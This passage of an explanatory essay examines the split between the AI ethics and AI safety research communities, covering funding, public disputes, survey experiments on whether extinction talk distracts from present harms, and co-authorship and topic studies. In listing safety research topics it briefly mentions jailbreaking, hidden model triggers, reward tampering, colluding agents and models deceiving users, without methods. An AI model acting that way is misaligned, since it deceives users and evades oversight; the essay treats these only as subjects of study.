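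AI safety also developed its own ways of recruiting people and circulating ideas. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a community held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Much of it grew out of effective altruism, a movement to do the most good per unit of money or effort. The paper's hypothetical example is a computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, argues on the forums and then takes a job building language models. Such a student could do all this without meeting a fairness researcher. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that these researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

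Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the ethics community in depth, so their study cannot show whether that community was any more open. The study appeared in a journal issue critical of the AI industry, alongside a paper on debunking robot rights, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

The two communities also had different funders. A 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute partly paid for Paul Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems*. The institute is a non-profit concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Larger sums followed from Open Philanthropy, the main foundation associated with effective altruism. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, a critic of the field, puts the foundation's spending on AI safety research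 at $336 million. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried added grants through his FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt.

FAccT depended heavily on technology companies. According to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), the conference raised $365,000 from sponsors in 2022, 71 percent of it from companies, and this covered nearly half of its expenses. DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and the foundation Luminate gave $75,000 each. The organisers were uneasy about such money. They had suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021 after Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two senior members of its ethical AI team, left the company, Times Higher Education reported. In 2022 the steering committee turned down Google and Meta but accepted DeepMind, which shared a parent company with Google. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) criticised these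 corporate ties in a paper at the conference.

A conference's annual budget is not fairly comparable with years of research grants, but the funders did differ. Many of AI safety's donors shared its central worry, while FAccT took money from companies whose products its members criticised. Most of this money arrived after the two groups had formed, however, so it better explains why the gap persisted than why it began. The institutions were also never completely separate. DeepMind, one of FAccT's largest sponsors, had its own AI safety researchers. David Robinson, who had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop, was working at OpenAI by 2023 and still sat on FAccT's steering committee.

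### The open quarrel

The argument that fear of future machines draws attention away from present harm was already in print by June 2016, when The New York Times published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* by Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft. She wrote that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, but that "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from discrimination in existing systems. She suggested that an "artificially intelligent apex predator" might seem the biggest threat to the affluent white men who dominated the discussion, but that people who faced bias were already under threat.

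The following May, Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) quoted the passage and replied that such arguments, "however valid", missed what worried Bostrom and people who thought like him. An injustice today does not make a later catastrophe less likely. Crawford's essay shows that the main argument in the dispute predates today's chatbots, but it should not be read as the workshops' position, because she was not one of the FAT/ML organisers named in the early calls.

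In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just taken leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that the "AI ethics" and "AI safety" communities "despise each other". Months earlier, he said, he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing. He compared the communities to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who quotes the talk, thought this exaggerated but partly true. He says in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that his own sympathies are mostly with the safety side.

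Four months after Aaronson's talk, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. It asked laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Gebru, Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, publicly objected to the letter within days.

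They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business. They attributed the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, in a statement on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute, and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring existing harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute behind the letter.

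### Does one worry crowd out the other?

The simplest form of the distraction argument is that attention and money are limited, so devoting them to extinction risk leaves less for bias, surveillance and labour conditions. In a 2023 Scientific American essay, Alex Hanna and Bender argued more specifically that corporate laboratories produce pseudoscientific reports that steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios, while the companies get away with toothless voluntary commitments.

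*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the argument into two steps: talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype distracts people from present harms. The first step is doubtful because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and the second because a rush of investment could also make people look harder at what the products do.

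Häggström replies that attention need not be fixed. News about extinction may interest people in the dangers of AI generally, and AI ethics may gain more attention from this wider interest than it loses to extinction risk. He cites Grunewald (2023), *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, which found that several indicators of attention and resources for AI ethics were substantially higher after the spring of 2023 than before. But the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier could alone have caused the rise.

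Häggström also observes that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. That may be true, but Bristow and colleagues record safety advocates dismissing ethics researchers' concerns as arguments about status or as political "pet issues", and people who hear this are unlikely to see the hostility as one-sided.

The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about catastrophic risks from AI. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their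 concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

In the second experiment, however, the catastrophic headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious the immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

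These results are strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers stop caring about discrimination. They have little bearing on Hanna and Bender's complaint, which was about regulators. A survey using five headlines cannot reproduce the effect of years of lobbying, and a foundation with a fixed budget does have to choose between grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question.

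Bristow and colleagues reject altogether the idea of two opposing camps. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether its recent progress is a real break with the past, and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and their answers do not divide neatly between ethics and safety. Many on both sides distrust the companies and want stronger regulation. Bristow and colleagues argue that the terms "ethics" and "safety" are also misleading, since a person singled out by a biased police system has a safety problem, and effective altruism is itself a view in ethics.

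## How far apart are the two communities now?

The public quarrels involved a few well-known people, so they are a poor guide to how thousands of other researchers behave. Two recent studies looked at research papers instead. Roytburg and Miller traced who writes papers together, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the papers are about.

### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, the main language processing conferences, FAccT, and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

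They searched for papers using 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules), and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". On 225 papers they had already sorted by hand, the search found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but its false positive rates were 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. They therefore used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to check the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 papers that matched a keyword and keep those mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Two human annotators checked a sample of 120 of the model's decisions and agreed closely with them.

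Keywords also determined each paper's field. A paper that matched only safety keywords was "pure" safety, one that matched only ethics keywords was "pure" ethics, and one that matched both was "mixed". Only 9.5 percent of the papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller then labelled each author the same way, based on all their papers, so someone with nine pure ethics papers and one pure safety paper would be a mixed author.

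The researchers built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking those who had written together. Its homophily, the share of links that join people of the same group, was 83.1 percent. To test whether chance could explain this, they compared the network with two kinds of randomised network, making 1,000 of each. The first kind kept every link but shuffled the group labels among the authors. The second kept each author's number of links but randomly changed whom the links led to. Fewer than one in a hundred of the randomised networks had homophily as high as the real one.

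Roytburg and Miller conclude that more than four in five collaborations take place within either safety or ethics. But their calculation seems to leave out every link involving the 51 percent of authors in the network who are classed as mixed. They report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' links lead to other safety authors and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links lead to other ethics authors. For every 100 links between the two groups, that makes 277 links among safety authors and 214 among ethics authors. So 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 percent, stay within a group, which matches their overall figure without counting any links to mixed authors.

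The 83 percent figure therefore describes specialists. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had chosen one another without regard to field, about half of their links would have stayed within a group, so the separation is real. But slightly more than half of the people who publish repeatedly on these subjects are not specialists by this measure. The measure is loose, because a single stray keyword can cause an author to be classified as mixed. The number of people who work seriously in both fields is probably much smaller.

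Roytburg and Miller's second main result concerns how much the connection between the fields depends on a few people. They took pairs of one safety author and one ethics author and found the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The best-connected 5 percent of authors, roughly 230 people, lay on 88.1 percent of these chains. (The abstract has "5% of papers", but the results are for authors.) The figure was still 86.4 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so the division between the fields adds less than two points. Most co-author networks have a few prolific people through whom most chains run.

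They also removed the 200 best-connected authors, which reduced the share of chains running through the top 5 percent to 50.8 percent. They call the connection extremely fragile for this reason, but the share fell to 47.5 percent with shuffled labels, so any network of this shape would be about as fragile.

The lengths of the chains suggest a smaller gap than the homophily does:

| Pairs of authors connected | Within 3 links | Within 5 links | Within 7 links |
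|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics authors | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If the field labels were shuffled, 21.5 percent of cross-field pairs would be within five links, compared with 16.9 percent in the table, so there is some separation. But an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety author than of another ethics author. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered among groups that seldom write together, and these groups are not much farther from AI safety than from each other. At seven links, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is no longer statistically significant.

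Roytburg and Miller do not compare safety and ethics with any other pair of subfields, so it is hard to say whether 83 percent is unusual. Researchers generally write with people who work on the same subject, and specialists in robotics and in translation might be just as separate without anyone calling it a schism. The comparison with random networks rules out chance as an explanation, but not ordinary specialisation.

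The study also covers much more than the fairness community. Only about one in eight of the papers came from FAccT, while a third came from conferences on language processing. The ethics keywords include "hate speech" and "copyright", so a researcher who builds hate-speech filters could count as an ethics author without ever attending FAccT. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints (papers posted online before peer review) because these may not represent the community well and might be counted twice, but many safety researchers publish their newest work that way. Since the data begin in 2020, two years after the last FAT/ML workshop, they cannot show when or why the communities separated.

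### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether ethics and safety researchers who never write together still work on the same problems. They used 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers were everything that FAccT and AIES had published from 2018 to July 2025, except talk and workshop proposals. AI safety had no equivalent conference, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and gathered the other 1,397 from laboratories, institutes and individual researchers.

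They counted words to find which were typical of each set, and one of them then sorted every paper by the risks it discussed and the remedies it proposed. That person saw only the titles and abstracts, in random order, which should have limited bias, but nobody repeated the sorting independently.

Typical ethics papers dealt with racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and "recourse", the means to challenge or change an automated decision. Only ethics researchers paid much attention to software that manages workers, unequal environmental damage and the collection of data without consent. Typical safety papers dealt with catastrophic risks, errors on unfamiliar inputs, and attacks that hide a trigger in a model. Safety researchers were also almost alone in studying outsiders who tamper with an agent's rewards, and agents that collude with each other or repeatedly improve themselves.

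Their methods differed too. Ethics researchers often involved the people affected by a system in its design, which safety researchers almost never did. Safety researchers monitored the written reasoning that some models produce before answering, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no ethics papers on this.

They also found several subjects that both fields study, usually for different reasons:

| Shared subject | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
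|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explaining decisions to the people they affect | Understanding a model's inner workings in order to monitor and control it |
| Benchmarks | Whether tests capture fair outcomes | Whether tests capture robustness, misuse and lack of control |
| Governance | Who is liable when a system does harm | How to keep a system technically reliable throughout its life |
| Misuse | Impersonation and, more recently, jailbreaking | Jailbreaking and other deliberate attacks |

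The two communities study interpretability for different reasons. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that someone can be held to account when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. A map of a neural network's internal circuits might help an engineer stop a model from deceiving its users, but it would not help a rejected loan applicant work out what to change before applying again. Some tools serve both purposes. For example, ethics researchers look for bias using autoencoders, which are networks that compress a model's internal signals into simpler features, and safety researchers use them to look for interpretable concepts.

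The ethics set excludes fairness papers published at NeurIPS, which might resemble the safety papers in mathematics and style, but includes a paper on jailbreaking if it appeared at FAccT. Choosing papers by venue tends to exaggerate the differences between the two communities, so the overlaps are the more convincing result.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the fields were converging. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared the two sets of papers year by year. The sets grew more alike because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. Ethics papers did not move closer to the average safety paper.

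They caution that researchers increasingly write with AI tools, which may be making everyone's prose more uniform. This would explain the growing similarity better than its direction, since ethics papers should then have moved towards safety papers too. Safety researchers may also have begun studying chatbots, whose users, offensive outputs and social effects ethics researchers were already writing about. In that case the two fields would share more subjects without agreeing more about which risks matter.

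### Working together

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which researchers deal with the divide:

- Radical confrontation: they try to discredit the other side, for example by accusing its founders of bad intentions.
- Disengagement: they avoid the argument, often by saying that they would rather focus on technical work.
- Compartmentalised coexistence: they share a conference or committee with the other side but keep to their own sessions and priorities.
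- Critical bridging: they spell out where they disagree and work together on the problems they have in common.

They did not count how many researchers behave in each way. They recommend critical bridging and think it should start with shared problems, because reconciling the two sides' values would be much harder. They also concede that confrontation may be more useful when a compromise would weaken the rules AI companies have to follow.

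Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat AIES, which began in 2018, as FAT* did, and has 833 papers, as one of the two main venues for AI ethics. This suggests that AIES has not become a shared venue for the two communities, although its name is broad enough for both. The classification is their judgement, however, not a count of who attends.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a more deliberate attempt to bring the two communities together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention it as a recent example of a community that could combine technical knowledge of safety with an understanding of society. Roytburg and Miller (2026) published their study of the divide in the proceedings of the association's conference in July. They praised the association for bringing safety and ethics together but complained that its call for papers still tended to put them into separate tracks. Neither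 study measured whether people who meet at the conference go on to write papers together.

Roytburg and Miller want IASEAI to set up joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both backgrounds. This might not bring the two communities much closer. Many of FAT/ML's founders were computer scientists, so a computer scientist and a sociologist could meet the requirement with a paper entirely about fairness. Their proposal for shared benchmarks addresses the divide more directly. A single test could require a chatbot to resist jailbreaking and to treat different groups equally. Its designers would need people from both communities to decide what to do when improving one made the other worse.

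Some joint work takes place outside conferences. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has nearly a hundred listed contributors. Those named in Roytburg and Miller's bibliography include Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, two prominent voices on the dangers of very capable AI, as well as Ed Felten, who spoke at the first FAT/ML workshop, and Narayanan, who later wrote the critical history of the fairness movement. The list does not show how closely these people worked together. But Roytburg and Miller did not count reports of this kind, so their network would miss even close cooperation on one.

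### A career in both communities

David Robinson, who spoke at FAT/ML in 2014, later led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October 2026. The name is common, but the careers match. O'Neil reported on mathbabe that the workshop speaker worked with civil-rights groups in Washington. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's biography, David G. Robinson co-founded Upturn, which works with civil-rights groups on digital technology, and then held posts at Cornell, Berkeley and Apple University. The Org, a career directory, lists the same four organisations for a David Robinson who is a member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team and joined in May 2023.

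At OpenAI he became head of safety transparency. He led the people who explained to outsiders what each new model could do and what risks it posed, and he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The job had something in common with the "accountability" and "transparency" in FAT/ML's name, but it dealt with large language models and possible harms that included catastrophes.

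Robinson announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic, where he wrote that AI companies were not being careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for caution. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. *Ex-AI Employee David Robinson Says They Built 'Alien Mind'* (Leeman, 2026) reported that, in a podcast interview a few days later, Robinson called AI "an alien mind" that its makers had grown rather than engineered. He also said he thought humanity would survive.

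Josh Marshall discussed the same interview in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. By his account, Robinson had joined OpenAI sceptical of both the grand promises about AI and the predictions of doom. After three years there, he could no longer be sure that the arguments about catastrophic risk were wrong. Marshall found him more credible than people who had come to AI through the movement that worries about extinction. He also wondered whether anyone could work at such a company for that long without absorbing some of its assumptions.

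Robinson changed his mind about what AI might become after watching the systems develop from inside a laboratory. Few fairness researchers have worked in one. Bristow and colleagues put disagreement about what AI might become near the centre of the divide. Robinson proposes that governments regulate advanced AI as strictly as nuclear power or aviation.
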